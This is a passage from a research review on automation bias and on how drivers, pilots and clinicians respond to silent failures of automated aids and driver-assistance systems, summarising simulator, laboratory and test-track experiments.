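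The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and uses three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow ones. Wickens and colleagues' objection is hard to answer for silent failures like the one at Mountain View, where the automation itself steered wrongly. The nuclear experiment shows that automation can help skilled crews handle a fault elsewhere in the plant, but not how well those crews would have caught an error by the automation.

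### Pilots with a wrong aid

One of the four experiments without students did make the aid fail. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested airline pilots who had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail, which require different responses. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, one aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended an action. Many pilots followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong.

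These results, from professionals in a realistic simulator, are close to what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of complex workplaces includes only the benefit from this experiment, under routine performance. The meta-analysis had counted performance after a failure only when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, which excludes cases where an aid stays on and gives bad advice.

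In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew a simulator alone, and the automated system falsely warned of an engine fire. The other engine indicators were normal. All the pilots who received the false warning shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. About two-thirds also remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been present.

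Shutting down an engine needlessly is an error of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice. A silent failure more often leads to an error of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the automation has not raised an alarm. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague compared the two kinds of error in students. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students using the aid noticed the event about 59% of the time, while students with the same gauges but no aid noticed 97% of such events.

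### Clinicians with a wrong aid

Radiologists can also miss abnormalities when an automated system misses them. In a 2023 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues showed six radiologists chest X-rays with results that supposedly came from AI. When these results wrongly labeled abnormal cases as normal, the radiologists missed between 21% and 33% of them, depending on how the results were presented. Without the results, they missed about 3% of the same cases.

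In a larger experiment in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, again supposedly from AI, and then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
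|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right but more than doubled accuracy when they were wrong. Even the most experienced group graded most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly. The experiment did not include unaided reading for comparison, so some of these mammograms may have been difficult to grade anyway. A wrong grade also does not always change what happens to the patient. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, so we can't infer from these results how radiologists would treat a system that rarely errs.

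In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a large language model. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%. The others, whose advice contained deliberate errors on three cases, scored about 73%. The training did not eliminate the harm from bad advice. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

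### Looking without seeing

People may follow bad advice because they don't check it, or because they check it and trust it anyway. A researcher needs a record of what each person looked at to tell which happened. Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which each reading appeared for ten seconds when the participant clicked on it. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. The researchers could tell from the log of clicks whether participants had looked at enough evidence to catch a mistake.

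In one earlier study with this kind of task, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and in another, 75% did. Most of them hadn't fully checked it, and they generally hadn't checked the aid's correct diagnoses either. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all the necessary readings accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that some participants in that minority saw the conflicting evidence and discounted it, while others looked at it without taking it in. Requiring operators to open every reading would therefore help only those who skip checks.

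### Exposure to failures in training

In the life-support studies, participants were more likely to accept diagnoses unchecked if the aid had never failed during their training. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than experiencing reliable operation did. Exposure to failures is therefore an attractive remedy, because a short demonstration might offset a long run of good performance. Such exposure may also partly explain why people with variable automation did so well in the task battery, since their automation repeatedly went through periods of poor performance.

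Telling people about automation bias has a more limited effect. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that training people about these errors reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Having two people monitor the system instead of one reduced neither. The omission result matters most for silent failures, because a trained operator can make a habit of checking each piece of advice, but when the automation misses something, no advice prompts a check.

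### Returning tasks to the operator

Another remedy is to have people do the automated task by hand from time to time. This is a form of adaptive automation, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as adjusting the degree of automation in real time to conditions such as poor performance or high workload.

The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes a separate experiment, again with 24 people, on whether people perform a task badly just after taking it back from automation. Participants did all three battery tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then took it back for another ten. They repeated this sequence four times. Their performance did not drop significantly when they returned to manual control. They also watched the gauges better while the computer handled the joystick task, but this benefit faded with practice.

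In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested whether manual control makes people better at catching later automation failures. Partway through the experiment, they had participants take over the gauges for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than people who had not had the break. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators need regular practice, but the break may also have worked by showing people how often the gauges went wrong.

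Some researchers have tried to choose the best moment for a switch by measuring brain activity. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 40 students and calculated an index of engagement:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta stand for signal strength in three frequency bands, and a higher index means greater engagement. The computer updated the index every two seconds and used it to switch the joystick task between manual and automatic control. For half the students, the switches depended on their own brain activity. Each of the others got the same schedule of switches as a student in the first group. This design separates the effect of good timing from that of switching itself.

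Timing the switches by brain activity had no significant effect on performance, but it improved situation awareness in students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency. In a second experiment, students could press a button to automate the joystick task for ten seconds at a time. They managed the fuel worse and reported a higher workload than students who got the same switches without having to ask for them, evidently because deciding when to use automation added to their work. Neither experiment handed the gauges back to the participant, so the results don't contradict the benefit that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found.

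### Accountability

Operators might check more carefully if they had to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and a colleague found in 2000 that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

In the 1998 study, however, telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because airline pilots already expect to answer for their decisions. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But conscientious pilots probably both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not show that an employer could produce the same behaviour by adding a rule.

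### Students, short sessions and frequent faults

Using students as participants could bias the results in either direction. Students have little training in the task and lose nothing if they miss a fault, so they may check less than a professional would. But they also know they are being tested, and experimenters often warn them that the automation is imperfect, which may make them check more. The experiments on professionals suggest that expertise gives some protection, as it did for the experienced radiologists, but not that it prevents missed faults entirely.

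Short laboratory sessions probably overstate how well people monitor automation in daily use. Participants in the original battery experiment used the automation for two hours, while a commuter can use a car's automation for hundreds. If monitoring keeps declining with experience, as it did in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments, detection rates in the laboratory are higher than in daily use. The decline might level off early, but three sessions are too few to tell.

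The fault rate in these experiments is fairly close to that in real driving, at least for minor faults. The battery's more reliable automation failed once every five minutes, while AAA's testers recorded an event about every nine minutes in Los Angeles traffic. Dangerous silent failures are much rarer. If they occurred once every 100 hours, an experimenter would need about 2,000 hours of testing for 20 people to experience one each. Researchers therefore make faults more frequent or plant a single one in a short session. Either way, participants encounter their first failure after far less trouble-free use than a driver might have had.

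## Driving simulator experiments on silent failures

A driving simulator lets researchers create a dangerous fault at a chosen moment, repeat it exactly and record what the driver does, without anyone getting hurt. Participants sit at a steering wheel in front of a screen, or in a full car cab on a moving platform, and supervise automation that the experimenters have programmed to fail.

### A steering fault in a 15-second trial

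Mole and colleagues tested a much wider range of steering faults than earlier experiments had. Twenty staff and students from the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car at 18 mph on a road without traffic. Each trial lasted 15 seconds:

1. The car drove itself along a short straight and into a tight bend, replaying the steering of a practised driver. The participant's hands rested loosely on the wheel, which turned with the car.
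2. Between five and nine seconds into the trial, the software added a small constant error to the car's rate of turn. The car began to drift towards one edge of the road, with no alert.
3. The participant took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel, then steered back.

A real car might drift like this if it lost track of one edge of its lane and began to follow some other marking. The fault had 28 versions. The most severe would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and the mildest in 19.5 seconds, which is longer than the trial. Each participant completed 192 trials, half of them while also doing a memory task.

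### The margin left at takeover

A driver who always reacted equally fast would gain a full second of safety margin for every extra second that a fault allowed. A driver who always waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge would gain nothing. The participants fell between these extremes. Without the memory task, their average time-to-lane-crossing (TLC) when they took over was

TLC at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × TLC at failure

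For a fault that leaves 4.7 seconds, this gives 0.33 + 0.36 × 4.7, or about 2.0 seconds. The average driver therefore took about 2.7 seconds to respond, about 1.2 seconds longer than assumed in the earlier example of the same fault.

| TLC at failure | Average TLC at takeover | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |
| 7.1 s | 2.9 s | 4.2 s |
| 9.6 s | 3.8 s | 5.8 s |

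For each extra second available, drivers responded 0.64 seconds later and kept the other 0.36 seconds as margin. This fits the idea that drivers accumulate evidence before responding, because evidence from a gentle drift takes longer to add up to the same total. The formula can't hold for extremely severe faults, because when less than about half a second is available, it implies that the driver takes over before the fault begins.

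Drivers who took over late also steered harder. The largest turn of the wheel after takeover was roughly

35.7 × (TLC at takeover)^−0.85 degrees

This gives about 20 degrees with two seconds left, 36 degrees with one second left and 64 degrees with half a second left. A driver can make such a correction safely at 18 mph, but at motorway speed it could throw the car into the next lane. The exact numbers apply only to this simulator and speed.

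### Mental load and variation

In the memory task, participants listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard either of two target letters, and kept count of each. They could do this without taking their eyes off the road. The task reduced the average margin by about 0.1 seconds. It also made steering corrections about 12% smaller than those of undistracted drivers with the same margin.

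These effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in responses. Mole and colleagues attributed 61% of the spread in margins to individual drivers responding differently from trial to trial, and 35% to differences between drivers. For the 4.7-second fault, a typical driver's margin varied by about 0.4 seconds around their own average. Retraining slow drivers would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem, because usually quick drivers are sometimes slow. However, the participants were few and similar in age, and a more varied group would probably show larger differences between drivers.

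### Predictions for ordinary roads

The car left the road in nine of about 3,600 trials (0.25%), each time after the driver had taken over. The simulator treated the car as a single point, so it recorded a departure only when the car's centre crossed the edge of the road. On a road 3 metres wide, a real car's wheels would have crossed the edge well before that.

Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict what would happen on ordinary British roads if a car stopped turning in a bend and went straight on. If the car starts in the middle of a lane of width w, on a bend of radius R, at speed v, its centre reaches the edge of the lane after about

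t = √(R × w) / v

If automated steering fails silently in a bend and the car goes straight on from the middle of a 3.65-metre lane, its centre soon reaches the lane edge. This takes 1.6 seconds at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, and 2.7 seconds at 70 mph on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres.

The team counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. For a fault that allows two seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of failures would be unsafe, or 4.4% with the memory task. These predictions are for drivers who expect a fault. Earlier research found that drivers respond about one second later when a takeover request surprises them. If drivers take that extra second to respond, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on the two bends.

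The rural prediction is an extrapolation, because the most severe fault in the experiment allowed 2.2 seconds. The rise is sharp because one more second of delay uses up most or all of the average margin, which the formula gives as 0.9 seconds on the rural bend and 1.3 seconds on the motorway bend.

### Drivers who do not expect a fault

In a 2023 simulator study, 22 drivers had a monotonous period of hands-off driving before the steering failed silently on curves. They rarely stayed in their lane. The conditions were very different from those in the Leeds experiment, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 0.25% found there.

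The Leeds participants encountered an error in every trial, so they expected one. Their instructions said that their main task was to keep the car on the road. They never watched the automation for more than nine seconds before it failed, which gave them little time to get bored, and their hands were already on the wheel. Any of these differences could plausibly add a second to the response time, and in the model one extra second is enough to make departures usual instead of rare. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

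*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) provides some direct evidence about expectation and distraction from non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs). Thirty drivers supervised a car at 70 mph on a simulated motorway, with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. In each of two 12-minute drives, the automation switched itself off six times and the steering angle shifted by 0.2 degrees. An icon on the dashboard changed, but there was no takeover request. In both drives, participants read out words from roadside signs, which made them look at the road. In one drive, they also played a touchscreen game that involved finding the upward arrow in a grid.

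Drivers responded to all 360 failures, but the centre of the car left the lane in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data (14%).

| Condition | Average takeover time | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 1.5 s | 15 |
| Signs and game | 2.2 s | 35 |
| Curved road | 1.5 s | 32 |
| Straight road | 2.4 s | 18 |

The paper's text lists the first two times under the wrong conditions, but its conclusions state clearly that the game slowed drivers down. Drivers responded faster on curves but left the lane more often, because a car that stops steering leaves its lane sooner on a curve. Takeover times alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the curves were safer.

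Participants knew from the written instructions that failures would occur. Their average takeover time still fell from 2.2 seconds for the first failure in each set of three to 1.6 seconds for the third. A driver with no warning and no previous experience of failure would probably be slower than any of these participants.

Eye tracking showed that, in the drive without the game, drivers directed 19% of their fixations at the dashboard and steering wheel area before a failure and 33% in the two seconds after it. Many evidently suspected a problem and were checking whether the automation was still on. That check works when the automation has switched itself off, but at Mountain View Autopilot was still on while it steered towards the barrier. A driver who checked the display there would have been falsely reassured and lost time.

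### Missed hazards

When the automation misses a hazard, there may be no drift to alert the driver.

In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues (2023) asked drivers to answer email on a phone while partial automation drove them through congested traffic in a large moving simulator. The automation then silently failed to respond to a hazard. The three drivers who took longest to look up all hit it. The team had modelled each driver's pattern of glances just before the failure, and the actual times to look up fell within the predicted ranges. This suggests the outcome depended partly on luck, because a driver who has just looked down at a message is in more danger than one who is about to look up.

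Drivers can miss such a failure even without a phone or game to distract them, as some did in the cruise control experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, but Louw's drivers responded to every failure. This may be because drivers notice a car doing something wrong more readily than a car failing to do something.

### A lane camera that points slightly wrong

A fault can also be too small to require a takeover. Lane-keeping cameras usually sit behind the windscreen, and a mechanic who replaces the glass may put the camera back at a slightly different angle. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, a camera misaligned by 0.6 degrees produced lane errors of up to 27 inches (69 cm).

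Romano, Maggi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, simulated errors of up to 66 cm with 16 drivers. The assistance only nudged the wheel, and the drivers steered throughout. The largest error shifted the car's average position by only about 10 cm, though by 20 cm for some drivers. On the motorway, drivers also made more small steering corrections. The share of time the car spent less than 3.5 seconds from the lane edge rose by three to six percentage points.

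Drivers continuously corrected the system's error, but their ratings of workload and comfort did not change significantly. Bainbridge described automation that hides a fault by compensating for it, and these drivers hid the system's fault in much the same way. A car maker that relied on complaints to find misaligned cameras might therefore miss them.

With only 16 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest change in the ratings. The error grew from drive to drive instead of varying in random order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results. Belron, a windscreen repair company with a commercial interest in camera calibration, paid for the study. Stronger assistance, like the steering in a Level 2 system, would presumably pull the car further off centre.

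### Silent failures compared with takeover requests

Research on takeover requests is far more extensive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over and how long systems give them. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver, the traffic and what the driver was doing.

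Many response times to silent failures lie in the same range as those to takeover requests, and some are shorter than the takeover-request average. However, the Leeds participants were watching for a fault, while drivers in experiments on takeover requests are often busy with another task because the system allows it. The comparison therefore does not show that alerts are useless.

Comparing how response times change when drivers have more time is more informative. The table shows the formula from Mole and colleagues beside an experiment by Shahini and colleagues listed in the review.

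| Time available | Average response to a takeover request | Average response to a silent steering fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 8 s | 2.5 s | 4.8 s |
| 10 s | 2.6 s | 6.1 s |

A takeover request is equally noticeable whether the driver has five seconds or ten, but a silent fault that allows ten seconds is harder to notice than one that allows five, because the car drifts more gently. Going from five seconds to ten adds about 4.5 seconds of margin after a request, but only 1.8 seconds after a silent fault. The drivers, tasks and simulators differed, so the exact figures are not comparable. Still, other experiments in the review also found that response times to requests rose only slightly, if at all, when drivers had more time.

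Designers can also choose when to issue a request, commonly seven seconds before the automation reaches its limit. In experiments that recommended a particular time, the recommended time left drivers with an average of six seconds after taking over. The average driver in the Leeds experiment had two seconds left after the 4.7-second fault. However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

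### Displays of what the car perceives and plans

One remedy is to show drivers how reliable the automation currently is. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared a continuous reliability display, a takeover request six seconds before a failure, and no display. Both the reliability display and the takeover request helped. When something on the road hinted that a failure was coming, drivers seemed to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the request. But in a silent failure, such a display may keep showing high reliability.

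In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang and colleagues tested displays that avoid this difficulty. They projected information onto the driver's view of the road, as a head-up display does:

- **Perceived objects.** Coloured boxes mark every vehicle, pedestrian and sign that the car has detected. If the car misses a pedestrian, there is no box around that person.
- **Planned path.** A green line shows where the car intends to go over the next three to five seconds. If the car has missed a hazard, the line may run straight through it.
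- **Both together.** The driver can compare the boxes with the path.

If a display accurately shows the car's picture of the road, the driver can look for a mismatch even when the car hasn't detected its own error. The 48 participants, all familiar with driver assistance, used one of the displays or none, by day or at night. Each encountered six silent failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and rated their awareness and trust after each one.

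| Display | Awareness compared with no display | Trust compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both together | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Awareness scores ranged from 2.3 to 7, and trust scores from 0 to 91. Showing both kinds of information produced lower awareness than showing perceived objects alone, perhaps because it cluttered the view.

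Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures, and the displays had no significant direct effect on this. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising drivers' awareness, which led to more successful takeovers. Their statistical model fits this account, but drivers rated their awareness only after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who had just failed to react to a pedestrian would probably give a lower rating, so awareness and success may be linked because success raised the ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

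With only 12 drivers for each display, the experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The team calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The circumstances of the failure mattered more. At night, drivers took over with about 0.6 seconds less to spare, and when the hazard was in view from the start, they had about 1.1 seconds more. The paper's results show slightly lower awareness at night, although its discussion describes drivers as more aware then.

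Worryingly, drivers who could see the planned path trusted the car more than those with no display, even though all six planned events involved a failure. If greater trust leads people to watch less, as the laboratory studies suggest it might, a path display could do harm over months of use. The display of perceived objects looks more promising because it raised awareness without significantly raising trust. However, drivers would have to keep checking for missing boxes, and noticing that something is absent is itself a hard monitoring task.

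### Taking the wheel from the automation

A driver who notices a fault may still be unable to correct it if the car resists the correction. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, with 24 drivers wearing virtual reality headsets. The simulated car overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated trial, it failed to detect a motorcyclist and followed a path that would have hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

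The team compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation both push on the wheel all the time, and the car responds to the combined force. In traded control, the automation gives way completely as soon as the driver pushes hard enough. It starts to take the steering back once the driver has applied less than that force for more than a second.

Drivers who had to push against the automation more felt that it understood them less. They said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go helped. But with traded control, a driver who relaxes too early during a silent failure may let the car return to the same path, because the automation still hasn't detected the motorcycle.

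The instructions warned participants that the system might make detection errors, and one occurred in each of the eight automated trials. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether drivers notice an unexpected fault. Because the participants were a small group of students and researchers, George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control.

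### Automation that responds to distraction

A car with an eye tracker can change who is steering when the driver looks away. Many driver monitoring systems eventually return control to an inattentive driver. *Adaptive automation* reports an experiment that compared this policy with its opposite. Thirty-one people drove on an empty simulated road at a fixed 70 km/h and, six times in each drive, had to change a CD in a player beside them. There were three conditions:

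- **Manual.** The driver always steered.
- **Backup.** The driver normally steered, but the automation took over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. It returned control after the driver had looked at the road for about 4.5 seconds.
- **Forced manual.** The automation normally steered, but switched off after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds.

| Condition | Share of time automated | Typical largest distance from lane centre | Workload rating | Drivers who preferred it |
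|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0% | 2.5 m | 47% | 8 |
| Backup | 22% | 1.7 m | 32% | 22 |
| Forced manual | 76% | 3.1 m | 47% | 1 |

The lane was 5 metres wide, so at 2.5 metres the car's centre had reached the edge. Forced manual driving kept the car closest to the centre on average, because the automation steered perfectly most of the time. But it also produced the largest deviations, because it returned the steering to drivers while they were holding a CD. The difference in largest deviations from manual driving was not statistically significant at the study's strict threshold. Part of the difference may also have come from the simulator's steering wheel, which did not turn with the automation, so the steering could jump when the driver regained control.

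The automation in this experiment never failed, so the results don't show that cars should switch automation on, rather than off, when drivers are distracted. Backup turns the automation on when nobody is watching the road, and people in the backup condition also looked away more. If the automation silently lost the lane then, the driver would be in the same position as the three people in Schwarz's experiment who looked up too late. Backup makes sense for automation that can be left unsupervised for several seconds, but Level 2 systems by definition need constant supervision. For these systems, an early alert while the automation keeps steering seems safer than either policy.

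### Danger, motion and rarity

As in the laboratory experiments, participants expect trouble but are in no danger if they miss it, which could bias the results in either direction. Louw and colleagues suggest that real drivers might hesitate while they work out whether the automation is malfunctioning.

Unlike a real car, the Leeds simulator also did not move or make vehicle sounds, so participants could not feel the car drift sideways, which may have slowed their responses. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the broader research. Those drivers may well have been trained testers, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the simulators.

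Many experiments also simplify what happens after the driver responds. Wang's simulator paused as soon as the driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, and the response counted as a success if it came in time. A real driver would still have had to avoid the pedestrian. George's participants had no brake pedal, although braking might have been the best response.

Finally, experimenters choose how often faults occur and how severe they are. A simulator can estimate the share of faults that drivers fail to correct, but not how many faults a car on the road will have:

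lane departures per mile = faults per mile × share of faults not corrected

Suppose a car had a two-second steering fault once every 1,000 miles. If drivers failed to correct 1.3% of these faults, as the Leeds model predicts for alert drivers who expect a fault, the car would leave its lane about once every 77,000 miles. If surprise raised that share to 75%, the figure would be about once every 1,300 miles.

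## Experiments in real cars

A real car provides the motion and some of the risk that a simulator lacks. Researchers still can't let people drive into solid objects, so most use a closed track and soft obstacles. Many also use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person with a second set of controls drives the car while the participant supervises what appears to be automation.

### Half an hour of near-perfect driving

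Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars (2018) tested whether 106 drivers would step in after a long period of highly reliable automation, in three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

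Sixteen of these drivers had read instructions and the other 60 had received more detailed classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise the car continuously and gave examples of things it could not handle, including objects in the lane. A test leader in the back seat watched the driver's eyes on video. If the driver looked away for too long or too often, the test leader triggered a message on the instrument panel, then a more insistent one if the driver ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

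The failure came at the end of the drive:

1. For 30 minutes, the car followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic.
2. At the top of a crest, the driver could see a stationary object in the lane for the first time, about 11 seconds ahead. It was either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag.
3. About eight seconds from the object, the lead vehicle hid it from view.
4. About three seconds from the object, the lead vehicle suddenly moved out of the lane. The test car did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

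Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. With a sample this size, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
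| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Pipkorn and colleagues call this event a system limitation rather than a silent failure because the drivers had been warned about such objects, but the driver faces the same problem in either case.

### Seeing the object is not enough

An operator who looks at a hazard can still fail to recognise that the automation won't deal with it. In the videos, drivers typically showed a first sign of surprise, such as stretching to see further ahead, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but they typically began to steer only about 1.5 seconds before. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never had a hand on the wheel during the event, about half never started to steer, and none braked.

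High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at almost the same time. But high-trust drivers began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that 0.8-second difference. In interviews or questionnaires after the drive, 95% of those who crashed reported having expected the automation to act. This fits the theory that drivers discount a hazard they think the car will handle.

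Drivers gave these reports and the trust ratings after they knew whether they had crashed, so both have the same weakness as the awareness ratings in Wang's simulator experiment. The steering times don't depend on drivers' memory, but the division into high and low trust does. Trust also can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

Some drivers might also have judged that a rubbish bag was harmless to drive over. In the third experiment, five of the 30 drivers who met the bag never steered, compared with one of the 30 who met the inflatable car. But drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the bag, so that judgement can't explain most of the crashes.

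Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, not just on looking. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) showed that looking still mattered earlier in the drive. Among 54 of the drivers, three habits during the preceding half hour predicted who was likely to crash: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common, and 70% of the drivers who crashed did it. A driver who has hardly followed the traffic may look up in time to see an object but too late to work out what the car will do about it.

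An algorithm that combined the three habits identified the drivers who crashed very well, and a car with an eye tracker could run it in real time. It would need to be tested on new drivers and other kinds of failure, since a rule developed on 54 people in one scenario may fit only those people and that scenario.

### Holding the wheel and steering the car

Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer any earlier than drivers in the same experiment who were free to let go. Their median steering response came 1.3 seconds before the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments were too small to rule out an effect of holding the wheel. Based on these results, a hands-on rule could plausibly cut the crash rate by 17 percentage points or raise it by 25.

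A hands-on rule may be more useful when the car steers wrongly, because the driver can feel the wheel move and resist it. The Mountain View driver's hands were on the wheel both times he corrected Autopilot before his fatal trip. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel. This requirement led to more successful interventions when the car silently drifted out of its lane.

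A later experiment suggests that steering the car protects drivers better than merely holding the wheel. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the inflatable-car event with 48 Volvo employees. Fifteen of them used adaptive cruise control and steered for themselves for half an hour, and none crashed. If they had crashed as often as the drivers who supervised full steering and speed control, the chance of no crashes among 15 people would have been about 1%.

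This result also partly answers an objection to the original experiments, that participants may have trusted the researchers rather than the car. They had little reason to expect harm on a test track with a safety driver in the back. But the cruise control drivers were on a test track too, and they avoided the object. The two groups came from separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result.

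### What a takeover request changes

The other 33 drivers in the repeat experiment used automation that did not need supervision. They could read a magazine or use their phones until they received a takeover request, the signal to switch the automation off. The request came nine seconds before the object for 17 drivers and 18 seconds before it for the other 16. None of them crashed either.

Drivers who had been free to ignore the road therefore did better than those who had supervised it for half an hour. The takeover request, which is absent in a silent failure, made it clear who was responsible and came early enough for drivers to take the wheel before the lead vehicle moved aside. Drivers who received the early request often braked before they could see a reason to.

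Simulator studies have found that drivers respond late and steer harshly after a period of automation, and some have found that longer periods make this worse. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a track with 17 drivers, who played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. They then received a takeover request before they reached a narrow path between traffic cones.

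| Condition | Average time to switch automation off | Time from first cone when steering began |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Not applicable | 3.0 s |
| After 4.5 minutes of automation | 2.9 s | 3.4 s |
| After 14 minutes of automation | 3.5 s | 3.2 s |

After automation, drivers steered no later than in manual driving, and nobody crashed, but they drove slightly faster through the cones and accelerated a little harder. Most of the extra delay after the longer period came from four drivers who did not hold down the buttons long enough and had to try again. Without them, the average was 3.1 seconds.

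In many simulator studies the request and the hazard appear together, so the driver has to find the wheel and avoid a collision at the same time. In this experiment, the request came five to seven seconds before the cones were visible, and the drivers had practised the manoeuvre. The fourteen-minute period was also short compared with the 50 minutes or an hour used in the simulator studies that found an effect of duration. The results therefore do not show that the simulators exaggerated the problem.

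### Training and attention prompts

Victor's attention reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as designed, but did not prevent the crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has also paid for experiments on how to keep drivers engaged.

Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, ran three of these experiments with prototype cars on test tracks. One tested how to prompt a distracted Level 2 driver to look at the road, and whether the prompts kept working over time. Across the project, the best ways of handing control back to the driver included a non-visual signal, which makes sense because a driver looking at a tablet could miss a visual one.

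Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, studied driver training. They modified an Infiniti so that they could vary how capable its steering assistance was, then gave 96 drivers training that either did or did not match the system's real ability. The drivers used the car on public roads and then on a test track, where they texted, watched videos or just drove. Midway through the track session, the car either left its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that another vehicle had hidden.

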